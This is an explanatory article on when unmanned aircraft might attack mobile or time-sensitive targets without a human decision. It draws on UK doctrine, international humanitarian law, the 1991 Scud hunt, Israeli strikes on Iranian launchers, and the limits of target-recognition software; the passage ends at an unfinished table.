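# Unmanned aircraft against mobile and time-sensitive targets: why a human decides, and when a machine might

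## Mobile targets, time-sensitive targets and the human decision

Armed forces use unmanned aircraft, which have no crew on board, to watch the ground and, with some of the larger types, to attack targets there. The person who decides on an attack may be on another continent. Whether the aircraft could one day make that decision itself is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and it is hardest to answer when the target can drive away or there is little time to act. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11), a 2011 doctrine paper from the British Ministry of Defence, gives an unusually specific answer for those cases in paragraph 311.

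The ministry considered that cruise missiles such as Storm Shadow and Tomahawk already did much of the job of attacking static targets that analysts had researched well. Mobile or time-sensitive targets would need a "man-in-the-loop", meaning a person who makes the targeting decision. The planners thought it inevitable that unmanned aircraft would eventually find and attack mobile targets independently, "with appropriate proportionality and discrimination", but "probably not much before 2030". They gave no date for time-sensitive targets that are static.

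### What the paragraph was for

This comes from a Ministry of Defence list of jobs that might suit unmanned aircraft, and is not a general rule about drones. Paragraph 311 deals with "deep" operations, which in practice means long-range attacks inside enemy territory. The planners thought unmanned aircraft could be ideal for this in uncontested airspace, since no aircrew would be at risk. But they wrote that legal constraints and immature technology might make other weapons the better choice in contested airspace and where communications are poor.

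The weak point of an unmanned aircraft is the data link, the radio or satellite connection to its operator. The remote crew can receive information from the aircraft and send it orders only through this link. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) describes the set procedure that an armed British unmanned aircraft follows if an enemy jams the link. It may circle or climb to regain contact, or fly home. This is safe, but the aircraft does not attack. A force that still wants to attack must either put a person in the cockpit or let the aircraft decide.

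In 2011 Britain had just switched its order for the F-35 Lightning II, a stealthy American-led fighter, to the version that takes off from a carrier by catapult. The Ministry of Defence expected that aircraft to cover distant mobile and time-sensitive targets until 2040, so the "man" in paragraph 311 was a pilot. The same note describes Scavenger, a planned unmanned aircraft that was to attack time-sensitive targets on land and at sea by the end of the decade. The ministry therefore objected only to relying on unmanned aircraft where the human decision might not reach them.

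Britain soon dropped the crewed alternative. On 10 May 2012, a little over thirteen months after the note appeared, the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, announced that Britain would go back to the short take-off and vertical landing version of the F-35. The National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2013), an audit for Parliament, gives the reasons. The estimated cost of converting a carrier had risen from £800 million to about £2 billion, and the ministry could not have had the catapult version in service until 2023, three years later than it had thought. *Carrier Strike* also says that the catapult version had more range and payload and would have met the military requirement for deep and persistent attack, which the short take-off version cannot meet. The ministry accepted the gap and said that it would not reinstate the requirement until it replaced the Typhoon fighter in the 2030s.

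This removes the assumption that a crewed aircraft would do the work until 2030, which had made that date acceptable. It does not affect whether a machine can tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

### How much authority the date had

A Joint Doctrine Note is less authoritative than formal doctrine. Ian Shields, a retired group captain, explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal *Air Power Review*, that such notes cover fast-moving subjects and skip some of the rigorous staff work behind formal doctrine so that they can be timely. They set out initial positions for later debate. The Ministry of Defence warned in the note's preface that the text was not a consensus position, though contributors broadly agreed.

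The planners also did not show how they arrived at 2030, but two other passages in the note suggest where the date came from. In one, they wrote that judging proportionality and distinction would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, and they gave the consensus estimate for its arrival as five to fifteen years from 2011, or 2016 to 2026. In the other, they limited the study to the period up to 2030. "Not much before 2030" therefore put independent attack at the end of the period they were studying, and is better read as a planning judgement than as a calculation.

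The Ministry of Defence withdrew the note in 2017 and replaced it with Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The replacement left out the note's conceptual material, some of which was to go into a separate paper on future forces. The planners of 2011 had written "inevitably", but the ministry now stated that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". The ministry's online catalogue has since marked JDP 0-30.2 as withdrawn too, and it directs readers to *UK Air Power (JDP 0-30)* (2022), the ministry's general doctrine on air operations. Paragraph 311 is now a historical forecast that does not bind any British force.

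### Targets that move and targets that cannot wait

A mobile target is one that can move between detection and attack. A missile launcher on a truck is the standard example. A time-sensitive target, which may or may not be mobile, is one that a force must attack within a short period because it is dangerous or will soon be gone.

A target can be time-sensitive without being mobile. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* (2019) gives the example of a bridge that ground commanders want destroyed at a particular hour to trap an enemy force. Planners can prepare this attack in advance, but it is time-sensitive because the bridge has to fall at the right moment. If the enemy then moves faster than expected and is about to cross, the commander wants an aircraft already flying on another mission to turn round and destroy the bridge at once. Some American airmen would keep the label "time-critical"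 for this second case.

The reverse also happens. A radar vehicle that has stood in the same field for a month is a mobile target, but nobody need hurry. The US Air Force warns its planners against matching planned attacks to fixed targets and improvised attacks to mobile ones, since its normal planning cycle is flexible enough for most mobile targets. The two categories overlap in the case that worried the British planners: a launcher that is about to fire and will then drive off. (American forces also speak of "sensitive" targets, where the expected civilian harm or the political consequences are serious enough to involve national leaders. A target can be sensitive and time-sensitive at once, which calls for more senior attention in less time.)

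A fixed target is easier because its location identifies it. Analysts can study an ammunition depot for weeks, establish what it holds and who lives nearby, and choose a weapon and an hour that limit the harm. A lawyer can check the plan and a commander can approve it before launch. The missile then only has to reach a point on the map. Something can still go wrong, for example, a bus may stop outside the depot while the missile is in the air, but people have made nearly all the judgements beforehand, with time to correct them.

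A target's coordinates become outdated when it moves. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 25 kilometres in half an hour. Someone or something then has to find it again and confirm that it is the same truck, or at least still a military one. They also have to check the surroundings again, since a launcher that stood in an empty field when the commander approved the attack may now be next to a school. Planners can decide before the launch which types of vehicle are worth attacking and in which area, but not whether a particular vehicle is one of them or who is standing beside it.

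Urgency creates a different difficulty. Analysts may have identified the bridge years ago, but there are only minutes to find out who is on it now. When a target is both mobile and urgent, identifying it and weighing civilian harm must both happen during the flight, with little time for either. If no person can take part at that stage, the aircraft must do both or give up the attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

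Military writers describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the attack is autonomous in the plain sense, because the machine, once launched or switched on, selects a target and attacks it with no further human decision.

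If the operator of an in-the-loop system is distracted, or the data link fails, the aircraft does not attack. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead in the same circumstances unless the designers have made the aircraft break off when it loses contact. In the jammed airspace of paragraph 311, a supervised system can therefore become unsupervised without anyone having chosen that.

In 2011 the Ministry of Defence used "on the loop" to describe flying an aircraft by monitoring an automatic control system instead of steering. Its planners noted that this reduces the operator's workload and may let one person oversee several aircraft, but makes that person less aware of what each aircraft is doing from moment to moment. They also wrote that a remote pilot who is in the loop can carry out the legal checks just as a pilot in a cockpit does, provided it can be shown that the sensors and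 other data give that pilot enough information. This condition matters because a person's approval adds little if they cannot see, for example, that a school is at risk.

### What counts as autonomous

"Automated" and "autonomous" mean roughly the same in everyday use and in much of industry, but the Ministry of Defence distinguished them in the note's second chapter. An automated system responds to its sensors by following preset rules, so a person who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction", and uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

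The planners held that an autonomous aircraft would have to match a human's understanding of the situation and would "in effect, be self-aware". They concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development met this standard, and that systems without that understanding should count as automated, however complex their control rules.

Suppose an aircraft searches a square of countryside and attacks any vehicle that its software classes as a missile launcher. Nobody approves the target or can stop the attack. In the plain sense this is an autonomous attack, with the human out of the loop. On the British definition the aircraft is automated, because it does not understand what its commander is trying to achieve. If its software learned to recognise launchers from example images, as most modern recognition software does, neither British definition fits it well. It does not understand intent,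 but nobody wrote the rules it applies, and nobody can use them to predict its next output.

Even the planners did not use their own terms consistently. They called the gun systems that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar bombs "fully automated" in the legal part of the note, but autonomous a few pages later, in the discussion of ethics. They also borrowed an American scale for a chart of future technology, with ten levels of autonomy from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms, and had to add that it used a different definition.

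How a government defines its terms affects what it promises. The Ministry of Defence kept both definitions in 2017, acknowledged that other countries and manufacturers use the words differently, and tied the British meanings to national policy on autonomous weapons. It then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Taken alone, that declaration rules out very little, since a weapon that picks its own targets by following rules would not count as "autonomous". The commitment of 2011 was broader on its face, because the ministry said it did not intend to develop systems that work without human intervention in the chain of command and control over weapons. The 2017 publication does, however, also stress human involvement in all critical decisions during a mission. Statements about the human decision are a better guide to what a force will permit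 than the word "autonomous".

The British Ministry of Defence also defined "unmanned aircraft" narrowly, excluding anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not designed to return, such as a cruise missile. This definition would normally exclude loitering munitions too, which are expendable aircraft that wait over an area and destroy their targets by crashing into them. Strictly speaking, the forecast in paragraph 311 therefore covers only aircraft that return to base.

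### The three legal rules

Putting something on a target list does not make it lawful to attack. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, requires a legal assessment before any engagement in an armed conflict. Three of the tests in that assessment come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and an aircraft acting independently would have to satisfy all three.

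**Discrimination**, which treaty lawyers call distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at military targets (Article 48). Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 allows attacks on objects only if they contribute effectively to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage.

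**Proportionality** forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated (Article 51, repeated in Article 57). Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the presence or absence of civilian harm afterwards does not by itself show whether the attack broke the rule.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

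When a target is mobile, the attacker must keep verifying it after launch and be ready to cancel. Even so, the Ministry of Defence thought an attack based on the aircraft's own sensor data alone would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly and obey the rules of engagement. It considered the technical step from human-approved attacks to such autonomous attacks small. The hard part was showing that the system could make the assessments, because distinction and proportionality often involve ambiguity. In 2011 the ministry judged a degree of autonomous operation "probably achievable now" for easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, and cited data from two British missiles, the anti-armour Brimstone and the anti-radar ALARM. It expected that experience to be of little help over crowded cities and coastlines, where it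 thought unmanned aircraft would have to work.

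## Finding a moving target before it leaves

When a target turns up too late for the normal planning cycle, American forces follow a sequence that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) call dynamic targeting, known informally as the "kill chain". The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, lists its six steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A commander's approval comes in the fourth step, so the time an autonomous aircraft could save by skipping that approval depends on how long the other steps take.

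### One launcher, six steps

A truck carrying a ballistic missile might wait under a road bridge until dark. Its crew would then drive to a launch point they had surveyed weeks earlier, raise the missile, fire it and leave at 40 kilometres an hour for another hiding place.

An infrared satellite quickly detects a missile launch by the heat of the rocket motor and sends rough coordinates to a control centre or a command aircraft. By then the first missile is already in flight, so an attack can only prevent the next one. To find the launch truck before it fires, a radar aircraft, a drone or a team on the ground has to be watching the right road at the right moment, and most of the time lost in this step comes from periods when nobody is watching.

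The satellite has only located a launch. To fix the target, a controller sends a drone or a jet to the area, and its crew search with a camera or radar until they have the position of a particular vehicle. Somebody must also establish that it is a launcher. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy states that forces engaged in dynamic targeting obtain this positive identification during the mission, in the fix step. Sending the sensor and searching both take time. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a summary of RAND research for the US Air Force, describes a trade-off between sensors. Radar that covers a wide area shows moving vehicles but can hardly tell military from civilian ones. A camera that can tell a tank from a truck covers only a small area and needs a lot of human attention.

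Once the crew have found the truck, they track it by keeping a sensor on it and passing its changing position to the controller. This occupies an aircraft that could be searching elsewhere. If cloud or a bridge hides the truck for long, the crew have to search for it again.

In the target step, a person with the authority to order strikes chooses a weapon and an aircraft, checks for friendly troops and legal restrictions, weighs the civilian harm, and approves or refuses. Collecting the information, reaching the right person and passing the order along each radio link all take time. How much time depends greatly on the rules. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 RAND study, describes how the American ambassador in Laos had to authorise every preplanned air strike there during the Vietnam War. A pilot who already has permission to attack any launcher in a given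 area may need only seconds.

To engage the target, the aircraft flies into range and releases a weapon, which takes time to arrive. A jet at 900 kilometres an hour needs almost seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and after a miss the crew must make another run. Finally, an analyst assesses the result from new images, which does not delay the first attack. If the assessment is wrong, aircraft may leave a working launcher alone or bomb a wreck again.

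### How fast the search area grows

If the hunters know only where the launcher fired, the area they have to search depends on its speed *v* and the time *t* since the launch. In open country the truck can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)². On a single road it can be anywhere on a stretch of length 2*vt*, since it may have gone either way. At 40 kilometres an hour this gives:

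| Time since last seen | Greatest distance | Area in open country | Length of a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 2.7 km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 6.7 km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 13 km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 40 km |
| 50 minutes | 33 km | 3,490 km² | 67 km |

The search area grows with the square of the delay, so tripling the delay makes the area nine times larger. A force that cuts its delay from ten minutes to five reduces the area by three quarters, but one that cuts it from 30 minutes to 25 still has to search about 870 square kilometres.

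The circle is a worst case, because heavy trucks mostly keep to roads, and on a single road the distance to search grows only in proportion to the delay. Every junction adds branches, so on a dense road network the search area grows more like the circle. In Iraq the roads helped the hunters a little. The RAND study quotes a sergeant in the Special Air Service (SAS), the British special forces regiment, who said that his men could see the fireball of a launch from thirty miles away and could then usually work out from the road layout where the launcher would go. But if a launcher reaches a culvert after three minutes and stops, radar that shows only moving vehicles will no longer show it, however small the search area.

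Continuous tracking helps far more, because *t* then runs from the last sighting instead of the launch. If a radar updates the truck's position every 30 seconds, the area of uncertainty never exceeds about a third of a square kilometre. While the track holds, a commander can take five minutes to decide without losing the truck, although it may meanwhile drive into a town or a tunnel.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

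In January 1991, at the start of the air war over Kuwait, Iraq began firing modified Soviet Scud missiles at Israel, and soon at Saudi Arabia. The missiles were inaccurate, but the American-led coalition feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab members of the coalition would then leave, so it put a great deal of air power into finding the launchers.

The fullest account is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), written by civilian and military analysts under Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University. Coalition planners had expected Iraq to fire first from fixed sites, which they could bomb on the opening night. They had also expected mobile crews to need several hours to launch and to reveal themselves through radio and radar emissions. Iraq used only mobile launchers, and the fixed sites served as decoys. Its crews avoided most emissions and, according to the RAND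 study, had cut launch preparations to less than half an hour, compared with the 90 minutes that Soviet crews could take.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a total of 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. The U.S. Air Force analysts counted about 1,460 strikes, because they left out support flights, as well as patrols that found no launcher and bombed something else. Nearly half of these strikes hit fixed sites or possible hiding places such as culverts and overpasses, and about 30 percent hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers.

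Iraq fired 88 of the missiles during the war. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 of the launches, and in eight of those cases they found a target well enough to release weapons. Nobody has confirmed that any of the eight attacks destroyed a launcher. (The RAND study describes the 42 events as sightings of launchers, but the survey has them as sightings of launches. A rocket flame is visible from far away at night, and the truck beneath it is not.)

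Accounts differ on why so few sightings led to an attack. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that only in those eight cases could aircraft get within range. The U.S. Air Force analysts, who worked from the mission records, blamed the sensors, and an earlier test supports them. In late 1990 American crews flew at night against a real Scud launcher and, even with its exact coordinates, considered it "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was not upright. During the war, telling the crew of an F-15E strike aircraft that a Scud had just left a given square mile was generally not enough. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour can drive from the centre of a circle of one square mile to its edge in about 80 seconds. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was more optimistic and gave an experienced crew a "pretty good chance" if they knew the position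 to within a kilometre or two, though even then they had only a few minutes.

The Iraqis made the search harder with decoys, some of which UN inspectors could not tell from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. The coalition's tactics may also have made it harder. Its patrols typically flew above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas rather than directly over them, and the Israelis complained during the war that this was too cautious.

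Special forces on the ground could get closer. When a British team found a target, it radioed the air operations centre in Riyadh, which relayed the message to a jet through an airborne command aircraft. According to the RAND study, weapons arrived 50 minutes or more after the target was identified, even after the coalition had improved the procedure. American teams in Laos had taken roughly as long two decades earlier. Some SAS men grew tired of waiting and attacked Iraqi vehicles with their own shoulder-fired missiles, which avoided the delay of the relay and the flight while still leaving the decision to a person.

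Aircrews claimed about 80 mobile launchers during the war, and American special forces claimed another nine to eleven. The U.S. Air Force analysts thought Iraq had probably started with between the high twenties and the mid-thirties, so the aircrews alone had claimed more than twice the whole fleet. After the war Iraq declared 19 launchers. UN inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. The analysts accepted that the coalition might have destroyed a handful, but they found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any. They thought most of the claims came from real hits on decoys, tanker trucks and similar objects.

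The hunt may still have had some effect. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards, and the U.S. Air Force analysts found it plausible that the patrols contributed to the drop. But Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week. The ground teams probably contributed less. They worked only in western Iraq, from which Iraq fired at Israel, and according to the RAND study, launches from the south, where there were no such teams, ran at about the same rate after the first week.

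### The hunts for Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel has since fought two rounds against Iranian ballistic missiles, the first in June 2025 and the second starting on 28 February 2026. Most of what follows concerns the second. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, based its report *Inside the Israeli Air Force's hunt for Iran's launchers* (2026) mainly on an interview with a reserve major, identified only as A., who flies an armed Hermes drone from a trailer at Palmachim air base. JNS reports that after the 2025 round Iran rebuilt its missile force and spread the launchers over a great many sites. A. says the launcher crews also learned to launch faster and have become harder to catch.

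The Iranian launchers are trucks kept in tunnels under mountains. They drive out, raise the missile, fire and go back inside within minutes. The Israeli Air Force had its drones circle for hours over places where launchers might come out, so that an armed aircraft was already there when one did. Searching for a truck only after it had fired would have led to the same difficulties as in 1991. Fighter jets, which carry heavier bombs but cannot stay as long, attacked factories and headquarters and tried to block the tunnels.

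Intelligence staff find the tunnel mouth days or weeks before a truck emerges, and the drone crew watch it. When a truck does emerge, the crew see it almost at once, so they have hardly any area to search. For launchers that Israel knew where to expect, this removed what had been the largest cause of failure in 1991. It did not help with launchers that came out of an opening the Israelis had missed or were hidden somewhere else, and A. says there would always be some.

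His account of the first day also shows how much time the engage step can take. His aircraft reached central Iran three hours after the campaign began, and on the way he saw two missiles leave for Israel. Over the target he found two more upright on their launchers, ready to fire within seconds. The drone flying with his missed, and then he hit. At another launcher both aircraft missed, so his crew worked out their mistake and came round again. They released the next weapon at the edge of its range, so it took unusually long to arrive, but the launcher had still not fired when the weapon hit. The crew had already identified the target and decided to attack it, so the time was spent flying and aiming.

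Jets also hunted launchers. Republic World's *Israeli Air Force Destroys 20 Iranian Missile Launchers, Hits Key Missile Hubs* (2026), an Indian outlet's report based on Israeli statements, describes an attack near Qom on 6 March. Intelligence staff saw signs of an imminent launch in satellite images and intercepted signals. Within minutes, commanders diverted fighters that were already flying nearby over Iran, which saved most of the flight time.

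Humans made all of these decisions in the sense that a crew flew each aircraft and released its weapons. It is unclear from A.'s story who above him had to approve a strike or how long that took. But he says that when a launcher crew comes out of a tunnel, "you take him down immediately", which sounds like advance permission to strike a particular kind of target at a particular place.

Israel did this with remotely piloted aircraft in defended airspace. Air defence batteries surrounded A.'s first target, and his unit expected to lose some drones and accepted this because nobody was on board. The British planners of 2011, by contrast, had thought unmanned aircraft ideal for long-range attack only in uncontested airspace. In its 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence recorded that Serbian air defences had brought down 15 unmanned aircraft in 1999, when NATO lost two crewed ones. The Israeli method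 also needs a long-range data link, so it would fail against an enemy who could jam that link.

The results look much better than those of 1991, but the figures come from the Israeli military. It claimed nearly 5,000 strikes on the missile programme in the first 24 days and said about 335 launchers had been "taken out of use". JNS puts that at roughly 70 percent of Iran's launch capacity. If the percentage refers to launchers, Iran started with about 480. *Israel says airstrikes trap Iranian missiles underground, disrupt launch network*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, gives a military count of more than 600 strike sorties against the missile force. As in 1991, the two totals may count different things, since one aircraft can attack several points in a sortie.

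"Out of use" is also a weaker claim than "destroyed", because a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel cannot fire but may return to use if someone digs it out. Ynet reports that Iranian forces brought engineering equipment to blocked sites to recover missiles, and that Israel bombed the equipment. Some of the reporting is also imprecise. The headline on the Qom attack mentions 20 launchers, but the article describes six launchers and more than 20 targets of all kinds.

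The claimed total also grew unevenly. Republic World put it above 300 on 6 March, the seventh day of the war, so it rose by at most about 35 over the next 17 days. The Israelis may have hit the launchers they knew about first and then found the rest much harder to catch, but a change in how they counted would produce the same pattern.

Launches are easier to check than kills, because people in the target country see the missiles arrive. Ynet quotes the Israeli military spokesman as saying that Iran fired fewer than 100 missiles on the first day and then about ten a day on average. JNS counts about 500 missiles in 339 waves, or one or two at a time, which fits the Israeli claim that Iran could no longer coordinate large salvos. This is good evidence that the campaign as a whole suppressed launches, but it does not confirm the Israeli figure of 335 launchers. Iraq's daily launch rate fell by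 two thirds after the first week of the 1991 war without one confirmed kill from the air. Blocked tunnels, dead commanders and crews who are afraid to come out also reduce launches. The 1991 claims were discredited only when inspectors counted launchers on the ground, and the Israeli figure needs a similar check before anyone can treat it as a result.

### How much of the delay is human

The 50 minutes of the British teams in Iraq cover the radio relay, the approval and the flight together. The RAND study does not separate them, so it cannot show what share of the delay went on deciding. If deciding took ten minutes, which is only an assumption, a force that removed that step would still arrive after 40 minutes. Without a continuous track, it would have to search more than 2,200 square kilometres. Even if half the delay was human and could be removed, the force would still have to search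 about 870 square kilometres.

The air patrols of 1991 give firmer evidence that human decision time was at most a small part of the problem. Aircrews did not see 46 of the 88 launches, and in 34 other cases they saw the launch but could not find the launcher. In those 80 cases (91 percent of the total), there was no target to approve. An aircraft with the same sensors and full authority to attack would have failed in the same way.

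The proportions may be quite different over a tunnel mouth in Iran. Suppose a launcher needs four minutes from leaving the tunnel to firing, and the drone's weapon needs one minute to reach it. The crew and their commanders then have three minutes to recognise the launcher and decide. A commander who takes two minutes uses two thirds of that time, and one who takes four is too late. A machine that decided in a second would have a real advantage here, but so would a crew given permission to fire in advance, as A.'s remark suggests the Israelis were. Human decision time therefore matters most when the force has already solved the search problem, and commanders can reduce much of it without giving the decision to a machine.

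A long flight can create pressure for autonomy even when a human approves the attack quickly. Vick and colleagues proposed a way to attack mobile launchers deep inside China, where aircraft could not safely patrol. A satellite would detect a launch, and a human controller would immediately authorise an aircraft outside Chinese airspace to fire a missile that flew at eight times the speed of sound. At high altitude that is about 2.4 kilometres a second, so the missile would take about seven minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of almost 70 square kilometres. A radar satellite would watch the area and send corrections. Near the end of its flight, the missile would release four small weapons to search for the launcher and destroy it by themselves. The controller would approve an area and a type of target, but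 no person would confirm the particular vehicle. This is an autonomous attack as the term is used here, and the distance is the reason for the autonomy, because the launcher could move during the flight that follows approval.

Vick and colleagues also wanted machines to help with the search. In their plan for wars like the one in Kosovo, where civilians were close by, software would discard most of the vehicles detected by radar, and a controller would look only at the few images that remained. A small drone would then fly lower for a closer look before the controller and the strike crew decided together. This use of software speeds up the find and fix steps, which took the most time in 1991, and leaves the approval with a person. It helps only if the software does not discard the launcher.

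## Recognising a military vehicle among civilian ones

The missile that the RAND researchers proposed for launchers in China would have relied on software to tell a launcher from a lorry, with nobody checking the result. A drone crew watching a tunnel mouth makes the same distinction by eye. In both cases, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given by the treaty to ambulances.

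When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The duty therefore does not require certainty, but it grows with the time and equipment available. A crew that can circle for ten minutes with a good camera has to check more than a crew with thirty seconds. The treaty sets no maximum error rate, so an attacker cannot prove it met the duty by citing a high test score for its recognition software alone. A low score can still count against the attacker, because relying only on software that is often wrong, when there was time for a second look, is not doing everything feasible.

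### A vehicle's type and its status

To verify a vehicle, the attacker has to establish its type and its current status. The type, such as a T-72 tank or a cement lorry, is a fact about the object. The status depends on who has the vehicle and what they are doing with it. Article 52 covers both, because an object can be a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use.

A tank is military by nature, but knowing its type is not enough to decide whether to attack it. Both armies in Ukraine use T-72s, so identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show whose it is. Friendly troops may have captured it an hour ago. If the crew has abandoned it, an attack is lawful only if destroying it still brings a definite military advantage, perhaps because the enemy could tow it away and repair it. An armoured vehicle may also be an ambulance. The British Army has used the FV432 both to carry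 infantry and to evacuate the wounded, and from the air the only visible difference may be a red cross. An army lorry full of evacuated villagers remains a military object, but the villagers count in the proportionality assessment and may make the attack unlawful.

A farm lorry carrying rockets to a firing position is a military objective because of its use, even though it looks like every other farm lorry in the district. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

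Some signs of a vehicle's status are visible, such as a red cross, a white flag or a burnt-out hull, and developers could train software to look for them. Other facts are not in the image. If a friendly brigade captured the tank this morning, for example, that information is in the brigade's reports, and somebody has to pass it on.

Recognition software is designed to distinguish between types of vehicle, such as buses and tanks. The Ministry of Defence was therefore too pessimistic about type when it argued in 2011 that a robot makes no distinction between a school bus and a tank, since both are "merely algorithms in a programme". Its argument is closer to the truth about a vehicle's status, because a program that outputs "tank" has no information about capture or surrender unless its designers have given it a way to get some.

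### How software gets from an image to a label

Automatic target recognition starts with detection, in which the software marks the patches of an image that differ from their surroundings in the way a vehicle would. It then classifies each patch. Most modern systems do this with a neural network, a program that developers adjust on thousands of labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The network calculates a score for every type on its list, and the scores usually add up to one. The highest-scoring type becomes the label, and its score serves as the confidence.

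Because the scores add up to one across the listed types, a vehicle not on the list still gets a label. A network trained on ten types of army vehicle and shown a combine harvester will return the army vehicle type with the highest score. Developers can add an "unknown" category or reject low scores, but the network does neither by default, and developers cannot collect examples of every object it might be shown.

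Next comes a threshold, the lowest confidence at which the system declares a target. Suppose a recogniser looks at 100 launchers and 100 ordinary lorries and gives each a score for "launcher". With invented but typical figures, the results might be:

| Threshold | Launchers declared | Launchers missed | Lorries declared to be launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
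| 0.95 | 55 | 45 | 1 |

The trade-off exists because the two groups overlap. A launcher half hidden by a bridge may score 0.6, and so may a lorry with a long pipe on its back. No threshold can accept the launcher and reject the lorry. In general, if the threshold is τ, the detection rate is the share of launchers that score at least τ, and the false alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that do. As τ rises, both rates can fall or stay level, but neither can rise. To improve one without worsening the other, developers need a better sensor or a better network, so that the scores of the two groups lie further apart. (With 100,000 lorries in the area instead of 100, even the bottom row would produce about a thousand false alarms.)

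Setting the threshold means deciding which mistake is worse. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, a student paper at the US Air Force's Air War College, defined the risk as the probability of a wrong identification multiplied by its consequence. He suggested that commanders could set the required confidence for each type of target, and that a machine that could not reach it would not attack. He accepted that a demanding threshold would sometimes cause the mission to fail.

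The proposal depends on the score meaning the same thing in battle as in testing. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Developers can check whether about nine in ten objects with that score are correctly labelled, but the result holds only for images like the ones they used. This is a serious limitation because recognition software tends to do much worse on images that differ from its training data.

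### The 99 percent score on MSTAR

Most of the published figures come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes an aircraft receives along its flight path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots with a dark shadow behind it. The spots come from metal edges and corners that reflect towards the radar, so they change when the vehicle turns or the radar beam arrives at a steeper angle.

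For about thirty years the standard test has been MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection from the 1990s released by the American military research agency DARPA. Its 14,557 images, at a resolution of 0.3 metres, show ten types of vehicle standing on grass, including the T-72, several armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies in the field still use MSTAR. Researchers usually train a network on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images of the same types taken at 15 degrees. Networks now get about 99 percent right.

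Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested what that score depends on by removing the vehicles. He blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a 16-pixel border of ground, and trained a modern network on the borders. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, probably because each type stood on its own patch of ground, although details of the collection are not public. When he showed the network only the vehicle, it scored 98.5 percent. The vehicle therefore contains enough information to identify it, but the standard score does not show whether a network has used that information.

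This is a single-author preprint, but its MSTAR result agrees with earlier work. Shaya cites German researchers who warned in 2004 and 2005, for the same reason, against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Other teams have since found similar effects with different networks.

MSTAR also has harder tests. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one in which the test images show versions of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, that were not in the training images. The versions resemble one another so much that the types are harder to tell apart. Crews in real armies constantly create this difficulty by adding armour, strapping fuel drums to the hull and turning the turret. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, such changes make vehicles of one type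 look less alike and may make different types look more alike.

### What happens in unfamiliar conditions

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-borne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle (cars, buses, lorries and special vehicles) in five settings, including a city, a factory and woodland. They count 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this includes every image twice, in two coordinate systems. The team then trained ten networks under several conditions and tested them under others. The table gives the best result from any of the ten. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

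| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
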